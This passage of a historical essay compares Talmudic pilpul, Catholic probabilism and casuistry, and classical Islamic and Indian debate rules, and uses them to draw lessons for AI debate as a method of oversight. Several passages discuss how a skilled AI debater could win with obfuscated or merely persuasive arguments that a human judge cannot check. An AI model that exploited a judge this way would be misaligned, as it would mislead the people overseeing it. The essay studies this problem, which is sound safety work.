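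Rabbenu Tam, a twelfth-century French authority and Rashi's grandson, asked what use a court could have for the "empty sharpness" of arguing that something the Torah calls impure is pure. The Hebrew article *None Is Seated on the Sanhedrin Unless He Can Purify the Creeping Animal* (Ben Iluz, 2021) collects commentators' answers. Rabbenu Tam answered that the judge must use his sharpness to prove something true. He suggested that the argument was about a narrower point, whether a person becomes impure by carrying the carcass without touching it. The medieval commentator Meiri thought the skill was meant for emergencies, when a court may have to depart from the law temporarily and needs some textual support, however slight. Samuel Edels, an early seventeenth-century Polish commentator, read the creeping animal as a symbol of a defendant who looks plainly guilty, and held that the judge must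 be able to find something to say in his favor.

Edels's reading fits the setting best. Just before the rule about the creeping animal, Rav Kahana says that if every judge in a capital case votes to convict, the court must acquit. The Jerusalem Talmud also connects the two subjects. Rabbi Yohanan says there that a judge without this skill cannot open the case for the defence. Zvi Hirsch Chajes, a nineteenth-century rabbi whom Ben Iluz quotes, compared the rule to the practice in France and Britain of giving even the worst criminal a lawyer. He thought a unanimous conviction was a sign that the court had decided in haste and nobody had looked properly for a defence. Judges who were incapable of looking for one would keep convicting murderers unanimously, and the murderers would go free.

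On this account, the court needed a clever argument so that judges would consider the other side, and no one took its cleverness as proof. The requirement may also have helped with the problem Meir's colleagues had, because a judge who can construct the snake argument is probably more likely to think of the thorn objection.

When rabbis had to choose between sharpness and knowledge, they chose knowledge. Horayot 14a and a parallel passage discuss two candidates to lead an academy. Rav Yosef was a "Sinai", who had mastered the sources as if he had received them at Mount Sinai, while Rabbah was an "uprooter of mountains", a dialectician of exceptional power. The sages of the Land of Israel replied that Sinai came first, since "everyone needs the owner of the wheat", in the translation in Sefaria's *Uprooting Mountains*. (Rav Yosef declined the post anyway, because of something astrologers had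 told him.)

Rabbis had practical reasons to value both the dialectician and the scholar of the traditions. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Pilpul*, the dialectician could decide new cases that the scholar of the traditions could not. But Talmudic rabbis also observed that clever people are often careless, and Rava, a fourth-century master, warned that finer arguments were more likely to end in false deductions. If Rava was right, greater skill in argument could make even a sincere scholar less reliable.

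### How pilpul worked

*Pilpul* comes from a word for pepper and originally meant any sharp argument about the law. From the late fifteenth century it also meant a way of studying the Talmud that developed in Bavarian schools. Jacob Pollak took it to Kraków, where he opened Poland's first yeshiva, or Talmudic academy. Outsiders have since used the word as a slur, often against Jews in general. Objections from rabbis are better evidence about the method, because these rabbis knew the schools and shared their purpose.

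The method rested on the belief that the whole Torah came from one revelation. As Jewish Virtual Library's *Pilpul* explains, an apparent contradiction therefore had to come from the reader's limited understanding. The reader's task was to find a distinction that resolved the contradiction.

The Talmud itself provides a good example, in a short argument that anyone can check. Two people come to court holding the same garment, and each says that he found it and that all of it is his. Under the Mishnah, each must swear that at least half is his, and then they divide it. However, the sage Ben Nanos holds elsewhere that when two parties contradict each other, a court should not let both of them swear. The two texts seem to conflict, but each person swears only that he owns at least half. They may have picked the garment up together, in which case both oaths are true, so even Ben Nanos could allow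 them.

In the Polish schools such arguments became much longer. The YIVO Encyclopedia's *Talmud Study* quotes Nathan Hannover's description of a typical day, from his 1653 elegy for Polish Jewry. Students prepared one page of the Talmud with Rashi's commentary and the Tosafot, the notes of Rashi's medieval successors. They argued about it until the head of the yeshiva arrived and answered their difficulties. He then gave a *hilluk*, in which he pointed out contradictions between the texts and resolved them. His solutions contradicted one another, so he resolved those contradictions too, and went on until the whole page made sense. A few weeks before the end of term, he let chosen students give a hilluk in his place.

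The participants normally used only that page and its two commentaries. They could ask why a sentence was so long, or why a phrase came second instead of first, but they did not bring in evidence from other parts of the Talmud. According to the YIVO Encyclopedia, the method produced some brilliant insights and many forced interpretations. The narrow range of texts probably made forced interpretations easier to defend, because the passage that would have refuted one was often outside those texts.

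Yahalom (2016), in the Hebrew study *Ha-Pilpul*, traces many of these habits to Rabbi Peretz of Corbeil in the thirteenth century. Students began with a difficulty in a passage, sometimes inventing one if there was none. Yahalom adds that the texts under discussion had no exact meaning, so formal arguments could support either side. The interpreter answered every objection until he reached the conclusion he wanted. Rashi said much the same of Meir, but now many ordinary students were learning to argue this way.

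An eighteenth-century argument shows what could happen when both sides were expert. It concerned witnesses to a crime who, according to other witnesses, were somewhere else at the time. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, had ruled that such a witness can be punished for perjury only if his absence does not also disprove the crime. Rabbi Hayyim Jonah tried to refute this by combining two passages of the Talmud. Under the first, testimony is invalid if the witness could never be punished on evidence that he was elsewhere. Under the second, a court may convict on the word of a man who says the accused assaulted him, as long as a second witness supports him. But if the victim was elsewhere, the assault did not happen, so under Maimonides's rule he could never be punished on such evidence and his testimony would be invalid. Since the second passage allows that testimony, Hayyim Jonah concluded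 that Maimonides was wrong.

Jonathan Eybeschütz, who reported this argument, defended Maimonides with what the Jewish Encyclopedia calls "even more ingenious combinations". To decide whether the attack or the defence was right, someone would have to understand both, as well as Maimonides and the two Talmudic passages. This dispute became harder to judge as it went on, whereas the dispute about the primes ended with a question the judge could answer by dividing by 7.

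### What the rabbis objected to

Complaints about scholars who argued for show are older than the Polish schools. *Sefer Hasidim*, a German book of piety from around 1200, advises donors not to support people who recite difficulties so that others will think they know the whole Talmud. Yahalom thinks this was aimed at the scholars who produced the Tosafot. He also cites an anonymous early fourteenth-century moralist who complained about "confusers" and told readers to learn to distinguish a real insight from a deceptive one.

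In the sixteenth century, Solomon Luria of Lublin accepted pilpul for students who had already mastered the basics but thought it took up too much of the day. The head of a yeshiva made his reputation with intricate hillukim and left the students to teach one another how to read the text.

Judah Loew ben Bezalel of Prague, known as the Maharal, went much further. *Chapter XXXI* of a study guide by Sholom Dovber Schneersohn, the fifth leader of the Chabad movement, summarises his attack. The Maharal complained that students argued for interpretations they knew were false and excused this as a way of sharpening the mind. He thought falsehood would never lead to truth, because a sound argument involves different questions and answers from an unsound one, and that students who practised on falsehoods would get used to them and become more foolish. He also blamed this training for leaving some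 students without clear knowledge of the law, so that they had to look up every ruling.

The best-known version of his complaint is that it would be better to learn carpentry or to sharpen the mind by playing chess. Chess players at least avoid falsehood, which otherwise "spills over from theory and into practice" (translation from *Chess in Jewish theology and practice*, 2009). Mordecai Jaffe, another leading authority of the period, warned against taking the method to extremes. In the seventeenth century, Jair Hayyim Bacharach protested against it in a published legal opinion.

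*The Maharal on the Yeshiva Cirriculum* (2016) reproduces a passage from Yaacov Dovid Shulman's biography of the Maharal that quotes Ephraim Luntschitz, a famous preacher whom the Maharal influenced. Luntschitz was appalled that an elderly rabbi would teach a hilluk when the rabbi and everyone else knew that the text meant something different. He had also known intelligent young men who would have done well at orderly study but could not excel at pilpul. Their fellow students thought them inept, and they gave up learning when they married.

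By this account, teacher and students all knew the plain meaning and still honoured the cleverest departure from it. A more perceptive judge would not have helped, because the judges were rewarding something other than truth. Rabbis and lay leaders also competed to lead their communities, and according to the Jewish Virtual Library, masters of pilpul gained higher status than scholars who were less brilliant but more conscientious. Those who succeeded chose and taught the next generation, while the students Luntschitz described left.

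Schneersohn reports in *Chapter XXXI* that Isaiah Horowitz, another member of the Maharal's circle, thought a single untrue idea spoils an interpretation, even if it comes with very many true ones. Horowitz meant this as a religious prohibition, but it also makes logical sense when a conclusion depends on every step. The true steps can do harm by making a listener more willing to accept the false one.

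These critics described how skilled argument had gone wrong in schools they knew, but they couldn't show how often it did. Luntschitz did not count the students who left, and nobody compared the rulings of pilpulists with those of other rabbis. Such a comparison would have been difficult because the correct ruling was often in dispute. The critics were also campaigning for a different curriculum, so they had an incentive to pick the worst cases.

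Readers disagreed about what counted as pilpul. According to the YIVO Encyclopedia, some dismissed as pilpul what others admired as brilliant insights. Aryeh Leib Gintsburg, an eighteenth-century master who often practised pilpul with his students, left his pilpulim out of his major book because "it is all vanity and of evil spirit", yet the Jewish Encyclopedia takes one of its main examples of pilpul from that book.

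### The case for pilpul

Defenders could reply that nobody was supposed to act on these arguments. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia, the leading pilpulists left their results unwritten to keep them from influencing practice. A rabbi with a practical question could consult the codes, above all the sixteenth-century *Shulhan Arukh*. Pilpul was meant to make students think for themselves.

Some of the exercises contained nothing false. Solving one riddle taught a student something true about the Jewish calendar. The riddle is how the younger of two boys, born two days apart in the same year, could turn thirteen first. They were born in a leap year, which has two months called Adar, the elder on the 29th of the first Adar and the younger on the 1st of the second. Their thirteenth birthdays fell in an ordinary year with only one Adar, so the younger boy's came on the 1st and the elder's on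 the 29th.

Keeping study separate from legal rulings protects the public from a student's bad arguments only until he becomes a rabbi, as many of these students did. The Maharal expected them to keep their habits of reasoning even if they dropped the particular arguments.

Israel Salanter thought the habits of pilpul were good. He founded the Musar movement, which taught ethical self-examination in nineteenth-century Lithuania, and most of the movement's teachers disapproved of pilpul. The RYS Daily's *Mussar Doctrine V* (2007) reproduces his defence. Salanter argued first that finding the truth requires a deep, straight-thinking mind, and that people can hardly develop one if they must aim only at truth at every step. They need the freedom to try every line of reasoning, including some that lead away from the truth.

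He also had a more personal reason. As a young man he had given up pilpul, suppressed his wish to show off to his peers, and resolved to pursue truth simply and concisely. He then noticed that he still wanted to display his intellect, and that this was biasing his reasoning, so that he called true whatever he wanted to be true. He decided it was better to practise pilpul openly and satisfy the wish there. He came to doubt that anyone except a select few could reason without this kind of bias.

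Salanter's confession is good evidence that a sincere decision to seek the truth may not stop motivated reasoning. It is weaker evidence for his remedy, because he reports finding the bias after he gave up pilpul but describes no comparable check on his reasoning after he resumed it. The Maharal would have expected resuming pilpul to make his reasoning worse. The two disagree about whether arguing for false conclusions improves or damages a person's judgement, and each could rely only on what he observed in himself and the people around him.

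They agreed more closely on what a student should learn before pilpul. Salanter required wide knowledge of the sources. Luria wanted students to master the basics first, and Schneersohn, drawing on the Maharal, allowed pilpul once a student knew the plain meaning of the passage. A student with that knowledge can at least notice when an argument departs from the text.

Some schools eventually changed what they taught. The yeshiva of Volozhin, which opened in 1803, abandoned the riddles and mind-sharpening exercises and made a straightforward understanding of the passage its first goal. According to the YIVO Encyclopedia, its teachers considered it intellectually dishonest to invent a forced reading just to reconcile authorities who disagreed, and preferred to disagree openly with an earlier commentator.

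By the end of the century, however, the method of Hayim Soloveichik of Brisk was replacing this approach across Lithuania. Maimonides, for example, writes in one place that prayer without devotion does not count, and in another that devotion during the first blessing is enough. Soloveichik proposed that there were two kinds of devotion: an awareness of standing before God, which must last throughout, and attention to the words, which is needed only in the first blessing. He could instead have read the second statement as a limit on the first. His school valued sharpness far more than comprehensive knowledge of the sources, and part of its appeal was that a brilliant student could learn the method fairly quickly.

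## Catholic casuistry and the dispute over probable opinions

A Catholic confessor had to decide, often on the spot, whether a person had sinned and whether to grant absolution, whereas a student of pilpul could leave practical rulings to the law codes. Priests prepared for this by studying casuistry, the practice of deciding moral questions by close argument from particular cases. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, theologians filled large handbooks with such cases. Many of the best-known authors were Jesuits, members of a religious order founded in 1540, and their conclusions set off a long dispute about how good an argument must be before a Christian may act on it.

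### How a confessor reached an answer

A case usually started from a rule everyone accepted and a situation the rule did not clearly cover. For example, Catholics had to keep the Lenten fast from the age of 21, and each fast day began at midnight. The Spanish Jesuit Antonio Escobar considered a man who would turn 21 at 1 a.m. on a fast day. For the first hour the man was still 20 and could eat as much as he liked. Escobar reasoned that because the man had a right to break the fast that day, he did not have to keep it at all. The argument is easy to follow, but a right to eat for one hour does not obviously extend to the other 23.

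When the handbooks disagreed, a confessor had to know which answers he was allowed to use. Theologians called an opinion "probable" if it had enough support for a reasonable person to accept it, so an opinion and its opposite could both be probable. The word did not mean "more than 50% likely". As *Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy* explains, nobody calculated with probabilities before the seventeenth century.

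Schuessler, in *Probabilitas*, describes two sources of this support. An opinion drew *intrinsic* probability from the number and strength of the reasons for it, and *extrinsic* probability from the competent scholars who held it. Theologians encouraged uneducated people to rely on these scholars, much as a patient today relies on a doctor.

### Medina's rule

The older advice was to follow the more probable of two opinions, or else the safer one, meaning the one with less risk of sin. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican professor at Salamanca, wrote that a person may follow a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable. Schuessler reports that most Catholic theologians soon accepted this doctrine, which is called probabilism.

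Probabilists defended their view by arguing that a law binds people only if the lawgiver has made it known, and that a law is not fully known while there are still good arguments that it does not apply. They also thought that ordinary people could not tell which of two respectable opinions had slightly more support.

Probabilists did set limits. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism* (1911), nobody could use a merely probable opinion to escape a debt or to decide whether a sacrament was valid. Nor could anyone use two opposite opinions at once. For example, a priest unsure whether midnight had passed on Friday could not both eat meat because Friday was probably over and put off Friday's last prayers because it probably was not.

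Probabilists disagreed about how many authorities an opinion needed to count as probable. Some early authors accepted a single learned theologian. Later authors usually required five or six, all notable for learning and prudence, who had reached the opinion independently. Even then, the opinion no longer counted as probable if the Church ruled against it or its supporters could not answer an argument against it.

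### How ingenuity enlarged what people could do

Suppose that every authority forbids some action, and an ingenious theologian publishes an argument for allowing it, based on a new distinction. The prohibition still has the better case, but Medina's rule lets penitents follow the new opinion if a reasonable person could accept the argument. Other authors then adopt the opinion in their handbooks, which gives it extrinsic support as well. The next theologian can start from the new permission and argue that a slightly different action is no worse. A better argument for the prohibition isn't enough to remove the permission. A critic has to show that the permission has no serious support left, or persuade Rome to condemn it. Under such a rule, Rabbi Meir's arguments would have made even his wrong rulings permissible to follow.

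An invented example shows how much difference persuasive skill could make. Suppose 40 theologians consider a mistaken permission, and each independently has a 10% chance of accepting it. The chance that at least five accept it is 37%. If a cleverer argument raises each theologian's chance to 20%, the chance that at least five accept it rises to 92%. In both cases, the chance that a majority accepts it is below 1 in 100,000. Real theologians also read one another, so a persuasive book could win over five of them without five separate judgements. The requirement of independence was presumably meant to prevent this, but it would have been hard to enforce.

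### The duel

The best-known example concerns duelling. Christian teaching forbade revenge, but a gentleman who ignored an insult could lose his reputation and career. Law and Religion Forum (2015) reproduces a 1656 letter in which Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician and philosopher, quotes several casuists' solution, which they called directing the intention. A person whose motive would make an act sinful adopts a permissible motive and then performs the same act.

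Hurtado de Mendoza, one of the casuists Pascal quotes, considered a gentleman who is challenged to a duel and is well known to have no religion. If he refuses, people will assume he fears his opponent rather than God, and will call him "a hen, and not a man". Hurtado argued that he may go to the appointed place, because there is nothing wrong with walking to a field, waiting there for someone, or defending oneself if attacked. Accepting a challenge requires an express intention to fight, and this gentleman intends only to defend himself, so he has not accepted the challenge and commits no sin.

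Most of the steps are reasonable on their own. But the gentleman is walking to the field because of the challenge, and he could avoid the fight by staying at home. Hurtado reached his conclusion by leaving the reason for the walk out of his description.

Paul Laymann went further and allowed a soldier or courtier to accept a challenge outright if he would otherwise lose his honour or fortune. Tomás Sánchez, in a passage that Pascal also quotes, allowed a man to issue the challenge himself if an enemy was using unjust lawsuits to take his life, honour or property. Sánchez added that killing the enemy privately would be better, since it would spare the killer the danger and the enemy the sin of duelling.

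The idea behind this was sound enough, since killing an attacker to save one's life is different from killing for revenge, and criminal courts still consider what a defendant intended. But a confessor has almost no way to check a penitent's intention, and a penitent who wants to fight has a strong motive to deceive himself about it.

Pascal found the weak point quickly, so this was not an obfuscated argument. His narrator remarks that Hurtado has carefully avoided calling the meeting a duel. Even with the flaw found, the permission stood as long as respected authors continued to defend it.

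### Critics outside and inside the order

Pascal wrote his eighteen *Provincial Letters* in 1656 and 1657 as a partisan, to defend Antoine Arnauld, a theologian facing censure in Paris. Both men sided with the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement whose chief opponents were the Jesuits. Pascal invented the friendly monk who explains casuistry in the letters as a comic character, and has him pick the most shocking conclusion from each author.

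The letters do report some of the casuists' qualifications. Two Jesuits thought that a man might in theory kill someone for slandering him, but said that nobody should do so in practice because there would be too many murders. Defenders of pilpul separated theory from practice in a similar way. But Pascal also tells of a servant at a Jesuit college in Paris who stole some pewter plates in 1647. In court the servant cited a Jesuit's argument that underpaid servants may sometimes make up their wages from their masters' property. The story is weak evidence because Pascal had it second-hand, but it shows how an argument in a handbook could reach someone who stood to gain from it.

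The Jansenists preferred a standard that no clever argument could satisfy. Sinnichius, a Jansenist professor at Louvain, held that one may not follow even the most probable opinion if it favours liberty over the law. This rule would exclude nearly all good arguments for permitting an act, as well as the bad ones. Popes rejected the excesses of both sides. On the Jansenist side, Alexander VII condemned the *Provincial Letters* in 1657, and Alexander VIII condemned Sinnichius's rule in 1690.

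Criticism from inside the Jesuit order is harder to attribute to partisanship. Tirso González, a Jesuit professor at Salamanca, wrote a book between 1670 and 1672 arguing that a person may act on a permissive opinion only if it is more probable than the prohibition. This position is called probabiliorism, from the Latin for "more probable". Its supporters argued that no prudent person who had seen the stronger case could still accept the weaker one. They added that anyone who sincerely wants to avoid sin should follow the opinion more likely to keep them from it.

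Probabilists replied that a stronger argument does not always cancel a weaker one, especially when the two rest on different grounds. They also pointed out that a person whose only aim was to avoid sin would have to obey every doubtful prohibition, as Sinnichius held.

In 1673 the general of the Jesuits refused to let González publish. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, Pope Innocent XI supported González and in 1680 ordered that Jesuits be free to write in favour of the more probable opinion. González himself became general in 1687, but his book did not appear until 1694. This history matters for extrinsic probability because, while the order was refusing to publish one side, the number of Jesuit authors on the other was poor evidence that they were right.

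### What the popes condemned

Alexander VII condemned 45 propositions in 1665 and 1666, and Innocent XI condemned another 65 in 1679. *Denzinger EN 1980*, taken from an English version of a standard collection of church documents, lists them all. Alexander rejected claims that a knight may accept a duel to avoid looking like a coward, and that an innocent man may kill a false accuser, the witnesses and even the judge if he cannot otherwise escape an unjust sentence. Innocent rejected claims that an honourable man may kill someone who slaps him and runs away, and that one may kill a thief to save a single gold piece.

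Several propositions concerned judges. Under one, a judge faced with two equally probable cases could take money to decide for one party. The apparent reasoning was that if either verdict is acceptable, the judge does no wrong by selling the choice. Under another, a judge could decide according to the less probable opinion.

The popes also condemned lax standards of probability. Alexander condemned the view that an opinion in a modern book should count as probable as long as Rome has not rejected it. In 1679 Innocent condemned the view that people always act prudently when they rely on some probability, "however slight". Another proposition he condemned that year shows how far standards had slipped. Its author thought it probable that a person does not sin mortally by bringing a false charge to defend his own honour, and added that if this was not probable, hardly anything in theology was.

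Both popes required a higher minimum of support and condemned particular conclusions, but neither condemned Medina's rule. Their lists of condemned conclusions are good evidence that trained theologians had defended them and that ordinary scholarly criticism had not eliminated them. The lists do not show how many confessors used these conclusions, or whether the most skilful authors were the worst offenders. Gentlemen were also fighting duels regardless of the handbooks, so casuists may have been excusing a custom they could not stop.

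### Replies in defence of casuistry

Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian theologian whom the Church later made a saint, first required people to follow the more probable opinion, then defended probabilism, and about 1762 settled on a view between the two. Under this view, a person need not obey a law if the arguments for and against its existence are about equally strong. The person must obey if the case for the law is clearly stronger, or if the law certainly existed and the doubt is whether it has lapsed.

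According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, Liguori's view differs little in practice from moderate probabilism, and the great majority of nineteenth-century theologians accepted probabilism. The doctrine therefore long outlasted the condemnations without returning to the conclusions that Pascal had mocked, which counts against the claim that it must end in permitting everything. Its defenders could fairly say that the abuses came from authors who set the minimum too low.

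Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended the wider method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with an American commission on the ethics of medical research, whose members often agreed about particular cases but disagreed about the principles behind them. They argued that reasoning from cases is a normal part of moral thought, as it is of medicine and the common law, and that its misuse in the seventeenth century does not discredit it. This seems right, but the method still depends on someone noticing when a new case no longer resembles the clear one. Hurtado also began from a clear case, self-defence, and changed the details until the case had become a duel.

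Recent historians treat probabilism as a serious answer to uncertainty. Tutino (2018), in *Uncertainty in post-Reformation Catholicism*, challenges its reputation for decadence and argues that it helped theologians deal with a world much larger than the one their authorities had known. Jesuits in Japan, for example, sent moral problems to the theologian Gabriel Vázquez. *Probabilmente moralmente legittime* (2019), a review of Tutino's book, describes probabilism as a particularly flexible tool that soon spread beyond the confessional. Some of its users had a stake in the conclusion. Schuessler notes, for example, that Juan de Solórzano Pereira used it to justify Spain's continued presence in the Americas.

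Schuessler reads probabilism as an early theory of reasonable disagreement. Suppose some members of a council think one policy is better supported than another but accept that sensible, informed colleagues favour the other. Medina's rule allows them to go along with their colleagues as a compromise, without pretending to have changed their minds. Such compromises would be difficult if everyone had to act on the opinion they found more probable. Asking only whether an opinion is tenable is reasonable for reaching a compromise, but it works badly when people want to know which of two opinions is true.

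### How the standard changes what skill can gain

Let *s* be the apparent strength of the case for permitting an action and *t* the apparent strength of the case against it. Under Medina's rule, a person may act if *s* reaches some minimum, say 50 points. Under González's rule, *s* must be greater than *t*. If *s* is 40 and *t* is 60, both rules forbid the action.

Now suppose better advocates add 20 points to each side, so that *s* is 60 and *t* is 80. Medina's rule now permits the action, while González's still forbids it. A general rise in skill is enough to get bad arguments accepted under an absolute standard, but equal gains cancel out when the two sides are compared. Liguori's rule is also comparative, since he tolerated only a small difference between the two sides. Courts face a similar choice when they set a standard of proof.

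Comparing the two sides gives less protection when only one of them improves. If the permissive side gains 25 points and the other gains none, *s* is 65 and *t* is 60, so González's rule also permits the action. This could easily have happened with the handbooks, because penitents had more use for ingenious arguments that permitted an action than for ones that prohibited it.

The judge in an AI debate has to name a winner, so debate is closer to González's position than to Medina's. It has no direct counterpart to the worst feature of probabilism, that a losing argument could still license an action. A casuist could also publish without facing an assigned opponent, and his readers could choose the opinion that suited them, while an AI debater always meets a reply and the judge ideally has no stake in the answer. Confessors were deciding whether to blame someone, and giving a penitent the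 benefit of the doubt may be right, but it would make no sense when checking a proof.

The probabilists pointed out that comparing the two sides works only if the judge can tell which has the better case, and they thought most people could not. Liguori's followers replied that experts had often already made the comparison, so others could safely adopt their conclusions. A person judging an AI debate on a question beyond human expertise would have no such experts to consult.

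## Islamic, Indian and Tibetan rules for debating in search of truth

Islamic, Indian and Tibetan scholars wrote rules for how to argue, whereas the popes tried to curb bad casuistry by condemning its conclusions. The rules covered who had to prove what, which replies counted and when someone had lost. The designers of AI debate are trying to write much the same kind of rules. Some of the earlier scholars doubted that any rule could restrain a skilled debater who only wanted to win.

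### Al-Ghazzali's conditions

The Persian jurist and theologian al-Ghazzali (1058–1111, often spelled al-Ghazali) attacked the practice of debate in *The Book of Knowledge*, the first book of his best-known work, the *Revival of the Religious Sciences*. As a young man, he had excelled in the debates that Nizam al-Mulk, chief minister of the Seljuk empire, held at court.

He thought scholars debated because rulers rewarded it. The first caliphs could decide legal questions themselves. Their less learned successors needed jurists, and scholars soon competed for the posts. When princes came to enjoy theological argument, scholars wrote books on its methods. Later some prominent men decided that theological debates led to bloodshed, and interest shifted to disagreements between two schools of law. If rulers had favoured some other subject, he writes, scholars would have taken that up and still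 claimed to be serving God.

Defenders of these debates compared them to the consultations of the Prophet's companions. Al-Ghazzali replied that a debate deserves the comparison only if it meets eight conditions. The debater must already have carried out his personal religious duties, and there must be no more urgent public duty to perform. For example, almost no town had a Muslim physician whose testimony was accepted in law, yet no jurist took up medicine. The debater must be able to form his own legal opinions, because a man bound to his school's view can't give it up even when he sees its weakness. The case must be real or likely, not just spectacular. The debate should take place in private, since an audience of sultans and celebrities makes people defend themselves whether they are right or wrong. The debater should look for the truth as he would for a lost object, and thank whoever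 finds it. He must let his opponent switch arguments. And he should choose opponents from whom he expects to learn. The debaters al-Ghazzali knew avoided strong opponents and preferred weaker ones they could confuse.

Al-Ghazzali also complained that debaters used the existing rules to avoid answering. A critic would say he knew of other explanations for a ruling but did not have to give them, because the burden of proof was on his opponent. Al-Ghazzali says such a critic was either lying or withholding religious knowledge from a fellow Muslim who had asked for it.

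In his view, debating for victory breeds ten vices: envy, pride, rancour, backbiting, self-praise, prying into opponents' lives, pleasure at their misfortunes, insincere friendliness, resistance to the truth, and flattery of the public. Some of these would also mislead a judge. For example, a debater repeats only the weak parts of his opponent's case, and when a rival arrives in town, he asks about the man's youth and bodily blemishes so that he can allude to them if he starts losing. Resistance to the truth is the most serious vice in a debate meant to find the truth. The debater comes to hate hearing the truth from an opponent, and objecting becomes such a habit that he disputes everything he hears.

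Al-Ghazzali knew these debaters well, but his account is a sermon rather than a systematic study. He compares living rivals with revered figures from edifying stories, and he says that even the wisest debater has several of the vices, which makes the charge hard to test. He concedes that rivalry keeps scholarship alive, much as the promise of ball games gets boys to school, and that an ambitious scholar may save others while ruining himself.

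The 2018 design for AI debate relies on something like that concession. A debater that thanked its opponent for a correction would lose the reward, so the design does not require goodwill and depends on the opponent to expose falsehoods.

### Moves and faults in *adab al-bahth*

Later Muslim scholars put more trust in procedure. Shams al-Din al-Samarqandi (d. 1302) turned the dialectic of jurists and theologians into a method for any subject, called *adab al-bahth wa-l-munazara*, or the manners of inquiry and argumentation. *Sequencing Critical Moves for Ethical Argumentation Practice* (Oruç, Üzelgün and Sadek, 2023) describes how the parties first agree on their terms, and then a claimant defends a thesis while a questioner tests it with three moves.

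Suppose the claimant says that a court should trust a witness only if another trustworthy witness has vouched for him, that nobody has vouched for Zayd, and that the court should therefore not trust Zayd. The questioner can make an *objection*, which asks the claimant to support a premise. For example, he can ask how the claimant knows that nobody has vouched for Zayd. The questioner may give a reason for his doubt but may not turn it into an argument of his own.

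A *refutation* challenges the argument as a whole and needs evidence. The questioner might point out that the second witness would need a third to vouch for him, and the third a fourth, so the court could never trust anyone. The claimant then has to repair his argument or find another, although the refutation doesn't prove that Zayd is trustworthy. Finally, the questioner can offer a *counter-argument* for the opposite conclusion, perhaps by pointing out that Zayd's account matches the written contract. The burden of proof then shifts to the questioner, and the claimant may object to the counter-argument or refute it.

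Scholars gave misuses of these moves names that describe faults of character. Doubting an undeniable premise without giving a reason was called arrogance, and insisting on a claim without supporting it was called subjugation. A questioner who produced a counter-argument before the claimant had defended his thesis committed usurpation, or haste if he did so at the very start. The dispute ended when one side had no answer left and fell silent. Gelenbevi, an Ottoman mathematician and logician, wrote that "it is not important through whose voice truth manifests".

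These moves would help against some obfuscated arguments, because only an objection requires the questioner to pick out a premise. In the debate about a huge composite number that Alice says is prime, Bob can't tell which of her two steps is false, but he can present the standard test as a counter-argument. Alice then has to find a fault in the test. This works because Bob's argument is short enough to check. If it ran to 1,000 steps, the judge would have little more reason to trust it than to trust Alice's.

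However, silence is a doubtful way to decide who is right, because an honest questioner may fall silent when the claimant's error is too well hidden. The scholars also disagreed about what a debate could establish on questions that allow no proof. Some held that opposing arguments could both be sound, and others that only one could be, even if nobody could prove which.

### Three kinds of debate in the *Nyaya-sutra*

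Indian philosophers tried to separate debate for truth from debate for victory. Nyaya is a school of philosophy devoted to logic and knowledge, and its founding text, the *Nyaya-sutra*, defines three kinds of debate.

In *vada*, two people take opposite positions and argue for them with evidence and with reasoning in five parts: a thesis, a reason, an example, an application and a conclusion. One such argument is that there is fire on the hill, because there is smoke; where there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen; the hill has smoke; so it has fire. People should hold such discussions with teachers, fellow students and others who wish them well and are not jealous.

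*Jalpa* has the same structure, but the debaters may also use quibbles, false rejoinders and grounds of defeat. *The Sarva-Darsana-Samgraha*, a later digest of Indian philosophies, describes jalpa as the talk of someone who wants only victory and will argue for either side. *Vitanda* is jalpa in which one party attacks the other's thesis without establishing a thesis of his own.

A quibble (*chala*) gives the opponent's words a meaning he did not intend. The Sanskrit word *nava* means both "new" and "nine", so if someone mentions a boy with a new blanket, a quibbler can object that the boy has only one, not nine. A quibbler can also take a general remark too strictly, answering the claim that Brahmins are learned by asking about a Brahmin baby. Or he can take a figure of speech literally, and reply to "the stands are cheering" that stands are made of wood. *Futile and false rejoinders* (Prets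 2001) calls quibbling a trick for confusing an opponent, and treats it as a separate question whether false rejoinders were also merely tricks.

A false rejoinder (*jati*) is an objection that rests on a superficial likeness or difference. Suppose someone argues that sound is impermanent because it is produced, as a pot is. The opponent answers that sound is also intangible, like space, and space is permanent, so sound must be permanent too. This objection fails, though it looks as good as the original argument, because motion is also intangible and does not last. A likeness supports a conclusion only if things that share it reliably have the property in dispute. Otherwise, one could prove that all things are alike because they all exist.

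The *Nyaya-sutra* lists 24 false rejoinders, with answers. One is to demand a proof of the example used in an argument, which could lead to endless demands for further proof. The answer is that the example doesn't need its own proof, just as nobody needs to fetch a second lamp to see the first.

There are also 22 grounds of defeat (*nigrahasthana*). A debater loses if he changes his thesis, repeats himself needlessly, says something irrelevant, has no answer, or breaks off the debate by claiming to have business elsewhere. He loses if he has stated a point three times and neither his opponent nor the audience can understand it. He also loses if he overlooks one of these faults in his opponent or wrongly alleges one, which gives both sides a reason to enforce the rules accurately.

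The rule about unintelligible statements would stop the crudest obfuscation, but not an argument made of clear sentences, one of which is false.

### The thorn hedge and Dharmakirti's reply

Some early authorities openly recommended tricks. Sasaki, in *Dharmakīrti’s Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic*, translates advice to physicians from the *Caraka-samhita*, an early medical treatise. Physicians should debate one another partly because a teacher who is excited and wants to win will blurt out secrets he would otherwise share only with a favoured pupil. When the opponent is weak and the audience is ignorant but friendly or neutral, the debater should use long, tangled sentences full of scripture, laugh at his opponent, give him no chance to speak and announce that the opponent has abandoned his thesis. The debater should not debate at all before a prejudiced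 audience.

A debater who follows this advice exploits the audience's ignorance. Competition brings out hidden knowledge, as the economists' models predict, but the same debater will overwhelm an opponent with words if the judges can't distinguish that from good argument.

The *Nyaya-sutra* defends arguing to win on more respectable grounds. According to *Parley reason and rejoinder* (Prets, 2003), the contentious kinds of debate were meant to protect truths that the school had already established, "just as thorns or branches are used for the protection of the seedlings", and not to acquire knowledge. The commentator Vatsyayana accepted the desire to win but ruled out debating for profit, honour or reputation.

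But a school with a false doctrine could use the same tricks to protect it. This defence of tricks therefore assumes that the debater has already found the truth by some better method. The tricks don't help a judge who has to decide which side has found it.

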